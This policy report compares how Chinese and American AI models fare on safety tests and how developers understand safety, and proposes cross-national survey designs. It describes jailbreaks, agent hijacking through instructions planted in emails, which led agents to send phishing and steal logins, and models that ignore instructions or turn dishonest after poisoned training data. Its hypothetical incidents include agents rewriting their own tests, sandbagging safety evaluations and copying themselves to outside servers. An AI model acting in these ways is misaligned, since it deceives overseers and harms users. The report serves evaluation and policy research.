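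In July 2026, CAISI, the US government's testing center, measured both the capability and the refusals of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It measured capability partly with ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an attack it can build from each. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. For refusals, CAISI used ten of the same tasks and counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused, but it was much less capable than the best American models.

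A weak model that complies with harmful requests becomes dangerous when its developer makes it more capable, as does a capable model that refuses them when someone gets past its safeguards.

A risk index combines the two measurements in one number, most simply by multiplying the share of dangerous tasks a model can do by the share of harmful requests it answers. A hypothetical model that can do 80% of the tasks and answers 10% of the requests scores 0.08. One that can do only 30% of the tasks but answers 60% of the requests scores 0.18, so the weaker model is riskier. If its developer doubles its ability to 60% of the tasks and leaves the safeguards unchanged, its score doubles to 0.36. A company's risk index can therefore rise even if the company hasn't become more careless.

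### Concordia AI's risk index

In late 2025, Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, the first in China to focus on catastrophic risk. Concordia AI runs the tests itself because developers' own assessments follow no common standard and outsiders can't easily verify them. The first report covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI scores models for capability and safety, and bases its risk index on both scores.

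Over the previous year, the highest index had risen by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemistry. Growing capability probably explains much of the rise. On one test of exploiting software flaws, the best score went from 55.4 to 91.7 within a year. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety.

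The results for individual developers don't divide neatly by country:

| Developer | Models | Risk index over the year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT | Low and stable in all four domains |
| Anthropic | Claude | Low and stable in all four domains |
| xAI | Grok | Sharp rise in loss of control |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Early peaks in cyber, biological and chemical risk, then declines |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Early peaks in the same three domains, then declines |
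| MiniMax | MiniMax | Early peaks in the same three domains, then declines |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Steep rise in biological risk |

OpenAI and Anthropic did best, but xAI, which is also American, did worse. New models are seldom less capable than old ones, so the indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax probably fell because their models had become better at refusing dangerous requests. Chinese regulators' standard for chatbots doesn't list cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, so the companies may have done some of this work for reasons other than complying with it.

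Weak safeguards were common among both Western and Chinese models. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. Concordia AI also tested the models against 31 kinds of jailbreak. Only the GPT and Claude models consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting them. Google's models, like the Chinese ones, did not.

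The loss-of-control results are harder to interpret. Concordia AI uses honesty as an early warning sign, since a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 on its honesty test, and 30% scored below 50. But a model that lies in conversation may be unable to copy itself to another server, so the honesty test measures danger less directly than a test of whether a model can break into a computer.

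Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026, released on May 29, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In July, Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its platform at the World AI Conference and reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" as multiple models crossed a key threshold. Risk indices can rise while safeguards improve if models' capabilities grow faster than their refusal rates. Some of the increase may also come from changes to the platform between versions. Both findings cover frontier models in general, so they don't show whether Chinese developers were catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic or falling further behind.

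### Tests by Chinese state institutions

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab published its own evaluation of models for the seven dangers in the framework it had written with Concordia AI, using the framework's red and yellow lines. It tested DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama, Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT and "o" series, according to Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The cyber tests included nine attack scenarios based on real software flaws.

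No model crossed a red line, which marks unacceptable risk, but some crossed a yellow line. The lab also found that more capable models tended to pose higher security risks. The tested models are now well over a year old, so these results don't show whether the models of late 2026 would cross a red line.

This evaluation was the basis for Clark's statement that China cares about the same safety risks as Americans do. It is good evidence that the lab's researchers care about these risks, because people don't spend months testing for scheming and self-replication without some idea of why they matter. It is not evidence about DeepSeek or Alibaba, which only made models that the lab tested.

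The lab's researchers have since made the evaluation harder by adding 17 complex hacking scenarios, and have begun to study agents that expand their own memory and tools without supervision. They also found that if only 1% to 5% of a model's training data was bad, the model could become dishonest about unrelated subjects. American and British researchers work on the same kinds of problem.

CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, tests Chinese companies' models with help from the industry alliance behind the 2024 safety pledge. In July 2025 it released results on how safe 15 models were when used for coding: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu, now Z.ai. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). The ratings can't show which company was more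 careful, because CAICT kept most of the results anonymous, or whether Chinese models were worse than American ones, because it tested no American models.

CAICT's other tests cover different parts of anquan. CAICT and Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes before answering and found that 6% of it touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk". It also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack.

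Jeffrey Ding now says he was wrong to conclude that CAICT's benchmark had shrunk, because he had missed the coding tests. CAICT's interest in technical dangers was therefore steadier than it had appeared.

For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for testing in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicize the results. A company that expects a bad result can presumably choose not to register. In an interview recommended by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, says that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming.

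### The American government's tests

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US Commerce Department. (NIST now calls it CAISSI.) President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate advanced Chinese models, and the government pays for the work. Its tests of leading Chinese models since 2025 have covered different things:

| Published | Chinese models | American models compared | Safeguards | Political slant |
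|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Much weaker | Four times as many misleading Party narratives |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | No result | High in Chinese, low in English |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | No result | No result |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 and several Opus models | Mixed | No result |
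| July 2026, with Britain | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models | Did not prevent attack attempts | No result |

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek found the widest gap in safeguards. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make it work for the attacker. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' login details.

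Nine months later, GLM-5.2 did much better on similar tests. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks, and none of the public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. It also answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, though many more than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the models answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. DeepSeek's results from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what Chinese developers in general are able or willing to do.

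*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no defenders. It scored 32% on ExploitBench but never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious kind of attack. The best American models did so on about 20 of the benchmark's 41 flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, slightly more than in CAISI's own test, so differences of two or three points mean little.

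### Political slant as a risk

CAISI measured political slant by asking models questions and counting how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points their answers agreed with. In the DeepSeek evaluation, V3.1's answers agreed with 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI used a larger set of questions for the December test, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. In that test, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI found the model only minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic.

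These scores add to the academic evidence that Chinese models avoid or slant political subjects. CAISI, a US government body, listed censorship beside security weaknesses as a possible risk to consumers and national security. It therefore treated political content and hacking as parts of one problem, as the Chinese standards do. But CAISI marked a model down for repeating the Party's views, while a Chinese assessor would mark it down for attacking those views.

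CAISI's political position is a reason for some caution. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But the center's methods were more careful than that statement suggests. It chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public test to check its setup. It also reported results that favored Chinese developers, such as that V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

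Testers outside government have found similar weaknesses. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. GLM-5.2 did refuse requests in CAISI's tests, but SaferAI's tasks may not have sounded malicious enough to trigger those refusals.

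The security firm Irregular tested the later GLM-5.3, which completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne reported that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. This behavior is closer to loss of control than to misuse, and the company selling the model would not want it either.

### Why weaker safeguards don't prove a different understanding

Together, the tests are good evidence that the leading Chinese models have been easier to misuse than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the models also differ in ways unrelated to how their developers understand safety.

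The largest of these is probably how the testers ran the models. In the refusal tests of July 2026, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them, with filters that detect dangerous requests. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without filters. This is the right way to find out what an attacker could do with a downloaded model, but a poor way to judge how hard Z.ai tried, because it leaves out any filters on Z.ai's own service. CAISI cautions that tests through the companies' own services might give different results, especially for safeguards.

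Users can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, so CAISI's figures are a lower limit on how easily people can misuse one. A developer that knows this might reasonably put less effort into refusals and more into keeping dangerous material out of the training data, or it might decide that the work isn't worth the money. A refusal test can't show which decision the developer made.

A small company may also have weak safeguards because it lacks money and staff. Finding jailbreaks and training a model to resist them takes skilled people and computing time. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, a small fraction of what OpenAI or Anthropic earned.

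The difference in test results may also reflect timing. CAISI (2026) estimated in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that the best Chinese models were about eight months behind the best American ones in capability. If Chinese companies' safety methods lag as well, a comparison of models from the same month compares a Chinese company's early attempts with an American company's later ones. This explanation has limits, because Concordia AI found that reasoning models were much more capable than other models but not much safer, so safeguards don't simply improve as capability grows.

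Finally, the language of a test can change the result. Kimi K2 Thinking's slant score was almost four times as high in Chinese as in English. Models might also refuse dangerous requests more often in one language than in another. If so, a company that did most of its safety training in Chinese could look more careless than it is when its models are tested in English, as could an American company whose models are tested in Chinese.

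### Looking for a matched comparison

A fair test would compare Chinese and American models of about the same ability, released in the same way and run with the same protections. None of these tests' headline results on refusals comes from such a comparison, but CAISI has most of what it would need to make one.

CAISI compares the models' abilities using a method from school examinations. It assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is one half. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a task.

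On that scale, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini at 749, with overlapping margins of error. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives it about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of success on any given task. GPT-5.4 mini would therefore be a much fairer comparison than GPT-5.5, though still an imperfect one, because it is closed and V4 Pro has open weights. CAISI compared the costs of V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini because their scores were similar, but it reported nothing about their refusals.

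OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek V3.1, both from 2025, are a closer match. gpt-oss has open weights, and the two models were similar in ability. In scores CAISI later published, gpt-oss was ahead on both cyber tests and V3.1 was ahead on the other six. CAISI included both models in its September 2025 evaluation, but for its headline figure of 8% for malicious requests, it combined the American models and compared them with R1-0528, so the figure doesn't show how gpt-oss did by itself.

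In Concordia AI's first report, models with open weights were generally about as safe as closed ones across all the developers covered, and scored notably lower only in biology. If that still holds, open release alone doesn't explain why Chinese models trail Claude and GPT. But this comparison wasn't between Chinese and Western models, and it didn't match the models for ability.

Comparing Chinese models with one another controls for more factors. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 all have open weights and come from companies under the same government, and CAISI tested all three without extra filters. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other two and appeared harder to hijack. These differences must come from something other than nationality, such as each company's methods, resources or priorities.

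Even a perfectly matched test would mainly measure what developers do. If Chinese models still refused less often, their developers would probably be spending less effort on safeguards or be worse at building them, but they could still have the same dangers in mind. Concordia AI and CAISI have both used Cybench, a set of hacking problems, to test models' hacking ability, which is some evidence that researchers in the two countries are concerned about the same dangers.

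### Should failures count for more than statements?

The China Media Project and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, are more critical. They argue that observable failures should count for more than what companies or officials say. If someone uses a Chinese model to empty a person's bank account, the developer's sincere concern about cyber risk does not help the victim. And since companies can easily make promises, their products may be the best evidence of what they care about.

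Testing the models is clearly the right way to judge how safe they are. A pledge to red-team a model does little to make it safe if the finished model helps build attacks whenever the user leaves out the word "criminal". Test results are less convincing as evidence of what developers understand, because a failure can come from ignorance, indifference, haste or lack of money.

A failure that continues after a public warning is more revealing. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 the month after CAISI published its results for GLM-5.2, and Fasano and colleagues still found the new model's safeguards easy to bypass. Z.ai could hardly have been unaware of the risk, so it probably put a higher priority on releasing the model.

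The same standard has to apply to American companies. Few people concluded from the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI doesn't know what loss of control means.

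## What evidence would settle the question?

Asking developers what they mean by safety would be more direct than inferring it from their models. Researchers have surveyed thousands of AI specialists about risk, but nobody seems to have published a large survey that compares engineers at Chinese and Western AI companies.

### What the existing surveys found

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) comes closest to providing such evidence. The survey was sent in October 2023 to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% overall, 10% among respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia, and 5% among those with one from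 North America or Europe.

The researchers educated in Asia appeared more worried. But "Asia" includes India, Japan and South Korea as well as China, and someone with a degree from Beijing may now work in California. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, also reports in its *FAQ* that people educated in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person it contacted.

The wording mattered about as much as the region. Some respondents were asked about extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the forecast reached 50% in 2116. If two similar English questions can produce answers 69 years apart, a Chinese translation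 could easily create an apparent difference between countries where people's beliefs don't differ.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that looks very different. The team asked 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 which one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% alignment and control, while about 11% named malicious use. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about disinformation.

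This survey provides little evidence about Chinese companies. Roughly 300 respondents worked in China, about 8% of those who gave a country, and 77% of the whole sample worked in universities or research organizations. If the same share applied in China, only about 70 of the respondents there worked in industry or government. The survey was available only in English, and O'Donovan and colleagues compared respondents' worries by gender, sector and several attitudes but not by country.

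Critics also dispute whether surveys should ask about extinction at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to take part. He argued that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. AI Impacts points out that the median estimate was still 5% among people who had given the subject little thought. That makes it unlikely that worried people dominated the survey, but it doesn't address the charge that the question is leading.

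An older survey did report results separately for researchers with Chinese and American degrees. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 researchers in 2019. On a scale from 0 to 4, people with Chinese undergraduate degrees rated their familiarity with AI safety research at 1.98 on average, and people with American degrees at 2.48. The gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but the groups had only 42 and 56 people. So few respondents worked in China that Zhang and colleagues dropped them from one of their comparisons.

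Their definition also shows how hard it is to ask about safety. They described AI safety research as work that makes AI sturdier, easier to trust and more likely to do what its operator intends. A chatbot trained by its developer to avoid the subject of Tiananmen is doing what its operator intends. An engineer who works on such political limits could therefore truthfully claim to be very familiar with AI safety.

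Smaller studies tend to describe Chinese developers as less worried. In interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people who knew the Chinese field described widespread doubt there about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. A professor from China called the country's AI companies "very application oriented". This evidence about the companies is secondhand. Several interviewees also described similar doubts in Germany and Britain, so Silicon Valley, rather than China, may be the exception.

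*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on people who build AI, found several studies in which Asian practitioners were enthusiastic about progress and played down ethical concerns. In one, Chinese practitioners hoped big data would narrow income gaps between regions, while others feared it would reinforce racial and gender inequality. A questionnaire limited to race and gender would have missed the regional inequality that the Chinese practitioners had in mind.

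Students are easier to reach than engineers. For *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, and 80% agreed that AI will do more good than harm. A longer version compares this with a 2022 Ipsos poll in which 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks. Corvino and Li translated many of their questions from Western polls to compare the answers directly. When they posted *Survey* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a reader still wondered how comparable the answers were.

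Researchers can be optimistic about AI and still fear it. Among those who told Grace and colleagues that superhuman AI would more likely turn out well than badly, 48% saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

### Making the questions comparable

These surveys haven't established measurement equivalence, which means that a question measures the same thing in both groups. A simple model of a survey answer shows what can go wrong:

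answer = *a* + *b* × concern + noise

Here *a* is where a person starts on the scale, and *b* is how far one more unit of real concern moves the answer. If *b* is smaller in one country, a strong worry there will look like a mild one. If only *a* differs, researchers can compare patterns within each country but not the two countries' averages. If people in the two countries think of different things when they read the question, adjusting *a* and *b* won't help.

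The usual check on wording is back-translation. One translator translates the questionnaire into Chinese, and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back into English. This should catch plain errors like one in *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025), a study of AI in China with a partly bilingual questionnaire. One option for the respondent's field is "AI technology in general" in English, but the Chinese (基础人工智能技术) means "basic AI technology". An engineer who builds apps might choose the English option but not the Chinese one.

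Back-translation probably wouldn't reveal the problem with anquan. The first translator would turn "AI safety" into 人工智能安全, and the second, knowing the field, would turn it back into "AI safety". The original and back-translated phrases would match even if Chinese and American readers had different dangers in mind.

Researchers could partly avoid the translation problem by describing events instead of using the word "safety". They could also vary the wording, asking a random half of the English speakers about "AI safety" and the rest about "AI safety and security". If the second half answered more like the Chinese engineers, some of the gap between countries would come from English vocabulary. Researchers could also randomly assign bilingual engineers to the English or Chinese version, which would show how much the language alone changes the answers. According to CISS at Tsinghua, unofficial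 US-China dialogues have covered "terminology clarification" as well as loss of control, and any definitions from those talks would be a good starting point.

Even with perfect wording, people use rating scales differently. Anchoring vignettes help correct for this. Everyone rates the same short cases as well as their own situation, and researchers compare each person's two sets of ratings. Suppose an American engineer rates the danger of losing control of a model at 5 and a data leak described in one of the cases at 3, while a Chinese engineer rates them at 3 and 1. The American looks more worried, but both rate loss of control two points above the leak.

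The correction can be large enough to reverse a result. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in their government's decisions. The Chinese respondents reported having more say. But more than 40% of them rated their own say below that of a fictional man who had no clean water, couldn't vote and suffered in silence. Once the researchers used ratings of vignettes like this one to adjust the answers, Mexico ranked higher.

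The method depends on everyone understanding the vignette the same way. A case about a chatbot criticizing the ruling party would make a bad anchor, because a Chinese engineer may think of legal consequences that an American wouldn't consider. A case about a leak or a wrong medical answer would be a better one.

Another advantage of new cases is that they are harder to judge from memory. AI Frontiers describes how Chinese academics, journalists and corporate researchers digest foreign debates about AI and pass the ideas on to regulators. A Chinese engineer who has read the same essays as an American counterpart can repeat the standard account of loss of control without believing it or being able to apply it.

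### When respondents can't speak freely

A Chinese engineer may not want to tell a stranger that political limits have nothing to do with safety, and an American engineer may not want to call their employer's safety policy a public relations exercise. A list experiment lets people reveal such a view without stating it. Researchers give half the respondents four harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, then about 40% of the second group agreed with the sensitive statement.

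List experiments in China have found much less support for the regime than direct questions have. *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg, 2019) found that direct questions overstated support for the government by roughly 25 percentage points. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, 2024) found that over 90% of respondents supported the Party when asked directly, while list experiments put support at 50% to 70%.

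Both studies covered the general public's views of the government, so the gap may be much smaller for engineers' views of AI. The gap could also be in the opposite direction if engineers exaggerated their worry about loss of control to agree with Xi.

The method's main drawback is that it needs a lot of people. If the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of about one, researchers need some 1,600 respondents for a standard error of five percentage points, which is probably more engineers than some Chinese start-ups employ. A direct question needs only 100 respondents for the same precision.

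A method called randomized response needs fewer people. Each respondent secretly flips a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 65% say yes, about 50 points of that come from the coin. The other 15 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% hold the sensitive view. Getting the same five-point error takes at most 400 people, but they have to trust the method and follow the instructions.

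### Whom to ask

Logogram chose its three Chinese scientists partly because they were among the most vocal on safety. That is a good way to learn what China's leading thinkers say, but it can't show which views are typical among developers. Sampling conference speakers has the same problem. The study needs people who train, test and release models, recruited in the same way in both countries. The contributor lists that many developers publish with their models would be a good place to find them.

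Researchers should match Western and Chinese developers by job, experience, the capability of the models they work on, and whether their company releases open weights. Otherwise they might compare a Chinese chip programmer with an American safety researcher and attribute any difference in their views to nationality.

Familiarity with AI safety is harder to control for. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Matching Western and Chinese engineers on familiarity would remove that influence. But if Chinese engineers know less about safety research because their companies don't value it, matching would also hide part of the difference between the two groups. Researchers should report the comparison with and without matching.

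### Twelve incidents

Suppose a Chinese university and an American one jointly recruit 150 engineers in each country. Before seeing any examples, each engineer lists up to five dangers that an AI developer should prevent. The engineer then reads twelve invented incidents in random order:

| Incident | Kind of problem |
|---|---|
| A chatbot tells a user that the governing party has no right to rule | Political |
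| A chatbot accurately describes a massacre that the government doesn't want discussed | Political |
| A chatbot insults an ethnic minority | Discrimination |
| A chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug, and a patient falls ill | Reliability |
| An agent leaks 50,000 customers' records | Privacy |
| Criminals clone voices to rob pensioners | Fraud |
| A companion chatbot persuades a lonely teenager to cut off all friends | Manipulation |
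| An attacker uses a downloaded model to shut down a hospital's network | Cyber misuse |
| A model gives a novice working instructions for growing a dangerous virus | Biological misuse |
| A coding agent rewrites the tests meant to check its work | Reward hacking |
| A model recognizes a safety test and deliberately does badly | Deception |
| A model copies itself to an outside server, and nobody notices for a day | Loss of control |

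The engineer first classifies each incident as an AI safety failure, another kind of problem or no problem, and gives a one-sentence reason. Next, the engineer ranks the twelve incidents by how urgently a developer should work to prevent them. Finally, the engineer chooses the mildest adequate response to each: record it, fix it in the next update, withdraw the model until it is fixed, or stop work on more capable models. Because caution is easy to recommend when it costs nothing, the last two responses come with a cost, such as three months' lost revenue.

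Half the engineers see the two political incidents set in their own country, and half see them set in an invented one. If Chinese engineers call the first incident a safety failure in both settings, political stability is probably part of their general idea of safety. If they do so only when it is set in China, they are more likely thinking of Chinese law.

The answers bear on each of the four levels of agreement separately:

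| Level | Would count for a shared understanding | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Majorities on both sides classify the same incidents as safety failures, for similar reasons | One side regards deception or self-copying as an ordinary software fault |
| Dangers | Both sides name similar dangers before seeing any examples | One side names loss of control or weapons and the other almost never does |
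| Ranking | Two engineers from different countries agree about as often as two from the same country | Engineers agree within each country but not between them |
| Practice | Both sides choose similar responses at the same price | One side would withdraw the model after an incident that the other would only record |

The ranking needs the most careful analysis. Twelve incidents make 66 pairs, and a measure called Kendall's τ (tau) counts how many of these pairs two people put in the same order:

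τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ 66

Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree. It equals 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no overall agreement and −1 for opposite rankings. Americans disagree with one another too, so the average τ between countries means little until researchers compare it with the average within each country.

Politics could distort the result. A Chinese and an American engineer might rank the ten nonpolitical incidents identically, while the Chinese engineer puts the two political ones at the top and the American puts them at the bottom. If both put the same political incident above the other, 20 of the 66 pairs are reversed and τ falls to (46 − 20) ÷ 66, or 0.39. Someone who saw only that number would conclude that the two had fairly different priorities, so researchers should calculate τ with and without the political incidents.

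With 150 engineers on each side, a gap of less than about 11 percentage points on a yes-or-no question could easily be due to chance. Engineers at the same company also influence one another, so the true uncertainty would be greater. A list experiment would be too imprecise for groups of this size, so the researchers would have to use the coin method for sensitive questions. They should also set the cutoffs for each row of the table beforehand. Scott Singer and Alex Colville, or people who share their views, could write down in advance which results would change their minds.

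Getting permission may be the biggest obstacle. China restricts surveys that involve foreign organizations and requires official approval for social surveys like this one. Officials would probably review the questions before any engineer saw them, and might remove the two political incidents. Answers about the other ten would still show whether the two groups agree about frontier risk. Employers in both countries would also be an obstacle, because few companies want outsiders asking their staff which accidents they consider serious.

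### How far one observation should move opinion

Until someone runs such a study, outsiders have to judge from what companies do. The value of an observation depends on how much more likely it would be if the two sides shared an understanding than if they didn't. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance if shared ÷ chance if not shared)

The table starts from even odds, or 50%. All the probabilities are invented to show the method and aren't estimates for any real company.

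| What the company does | Chance if shared | Chance if not shared | Ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends a safety forum | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 56% |
| Delays a release at serious cost | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 80% |
| Delays a release at little cost | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 57% |
| Does something the law requires | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 50% |
| Has not delayed a release at serious cost | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 40% |

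Attending the forum is the most common voluntary act in the table, but it is very weak evidence of a shared understanding. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 is probably closer to the delay that sacrifices little than to the serious one. As the last row shows, if a company that shared the understanding would delay a release 40% of the time, a record with no delays is mild evidence that the company doesn't share it.

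Attending more forums adds much less evidence than the first visit, because the same motive, such as wanting to look respectable, could explain every visit. Multiplying the ratio for attendance again for each forum would therefore overstate the evidence, raising even odds to 92% after ten visits.

People who start with different estimates will still disagree after seeing the same evidence. A serious delay would move someone who began at 20% up to 50% and someone who began at 80% up to 94%, which would narrow the gap between them.

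### Evidence worth looking for

Some observations would be much more informative than another pledge or conference:

| Observation | What it would show | How obtainable |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents from before a release | Which dangers staff discussed, and why they went ahead | Occasionally through lawsuits or leaks in the United States; rarely in China |
| Spending on each kind of safety work | How a company ranks the dangers | Total research spending at listed companies; the breakdown only with a company's consent |
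| A release abandoned at real cost | How much a company will give up | Only if the company announces it or someone leaks it |
| Incident reports shared with a rival | What a company thinks others need to know | Possible, but companies have little reason to volunteer |
| Joint testing | Whether testers agree on what counts as a failure | Possible now for models with open weights |
| Mutual recognition of results | Whether regulators trust each other's tests and pass marks | Only proposals so far |

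Internal documents would be the best evidence of what people believed, especially if they wrote them before outsiders were paying attention. Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon put some of its reasoning on the record, but no comparable case has made a leading Chinese developer's files public.

Budgets would need a detailed breakdown, because a department with "safety" in its name may spend its time on political content or on cleaning training data. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July 2026 policy dialogue complained that they could see little of frontier laboratories' internal practices beyond model cards and published frameworks. Some participants suggested deciding separately what companies should publish and what they should show only to evaluators. A trusted evaluator could then report the share of its computing power each company uses for frontier tests, without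 revealing anything else.

Abandoning the release of a dangerous model is strong evidence that a company's concern about safety is sincere, but outsiders won't know about it if the company does so quietly. Companies that delay a release for publicity will announce it, so observers will tend to notice the less sincere cases. New export controls in both countries make it even harder to tell whether a company held back a model by choice.

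A developer that shares an incident report with a rival puts itself at a disadvantage, because the report reveals a weakness and perhaps a technique. If Z.ai privately warned Anthropic that a Z.ai model had hidden its abilities from testers, the warning would show that Z.ai recognized the behavior, thought it serious and expected Anthropic to agree. Xiao's *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* calls for stronger channels between the two countries on major AI incidents. The governments announced one in September 2026, but reports between governments would mainly show what officials, rather than developers, consider important.

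Tanner and colleagues warn that different methods of reporting incidents could prevent meaningful comparisons between jurisdictions, and note that New York and California have already had to coordinate on what counts as an AI incident. If two American states need to do that, the American and Chinese governments almost certainly do too. If both governments agreed on a list of reportable incidents, that would be good evidence that at least their officials share an understanding of AI safety.

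### Joint testing and mutual recognition

Joint testing is probably the easiest item in the table to arrange. Xiao also proposes that the two countries support joint discussions of AI evaluation and safety testing, which would stop short of running tests together. A team from each country could go further, without access to anyone's secrets, by testing one Chinese and one American open-weight model. Both teams would download both models, run the same tests with the same settings, and separately write down which results they considered unacceptable.

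If the teams got the same scores but disagreed about which were acceptable, they would differ on thresholds. If one team wanted to add questions about national unity and the other refused, they would differ on what safety means. Either outcome would be more informative than a joint statement, because negotiators can choose words that each side reads differently.

The technical basis for a joint test exists. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites a finding that Shanghai AI Lab's evaluations of frontier risk use some of the same methods as those in the United States and Britain. It also reports that Chinese laboratories acknowledge testing for dangerous capabilities but haven't systematically adopted it. A test run only by Shanghai AI Lab and CAISI would therefore show that the specialists agree, which is already fairly likely. The test would be more informative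 if engineers from Alibaba or Moonshot took part and their company acted on the results.

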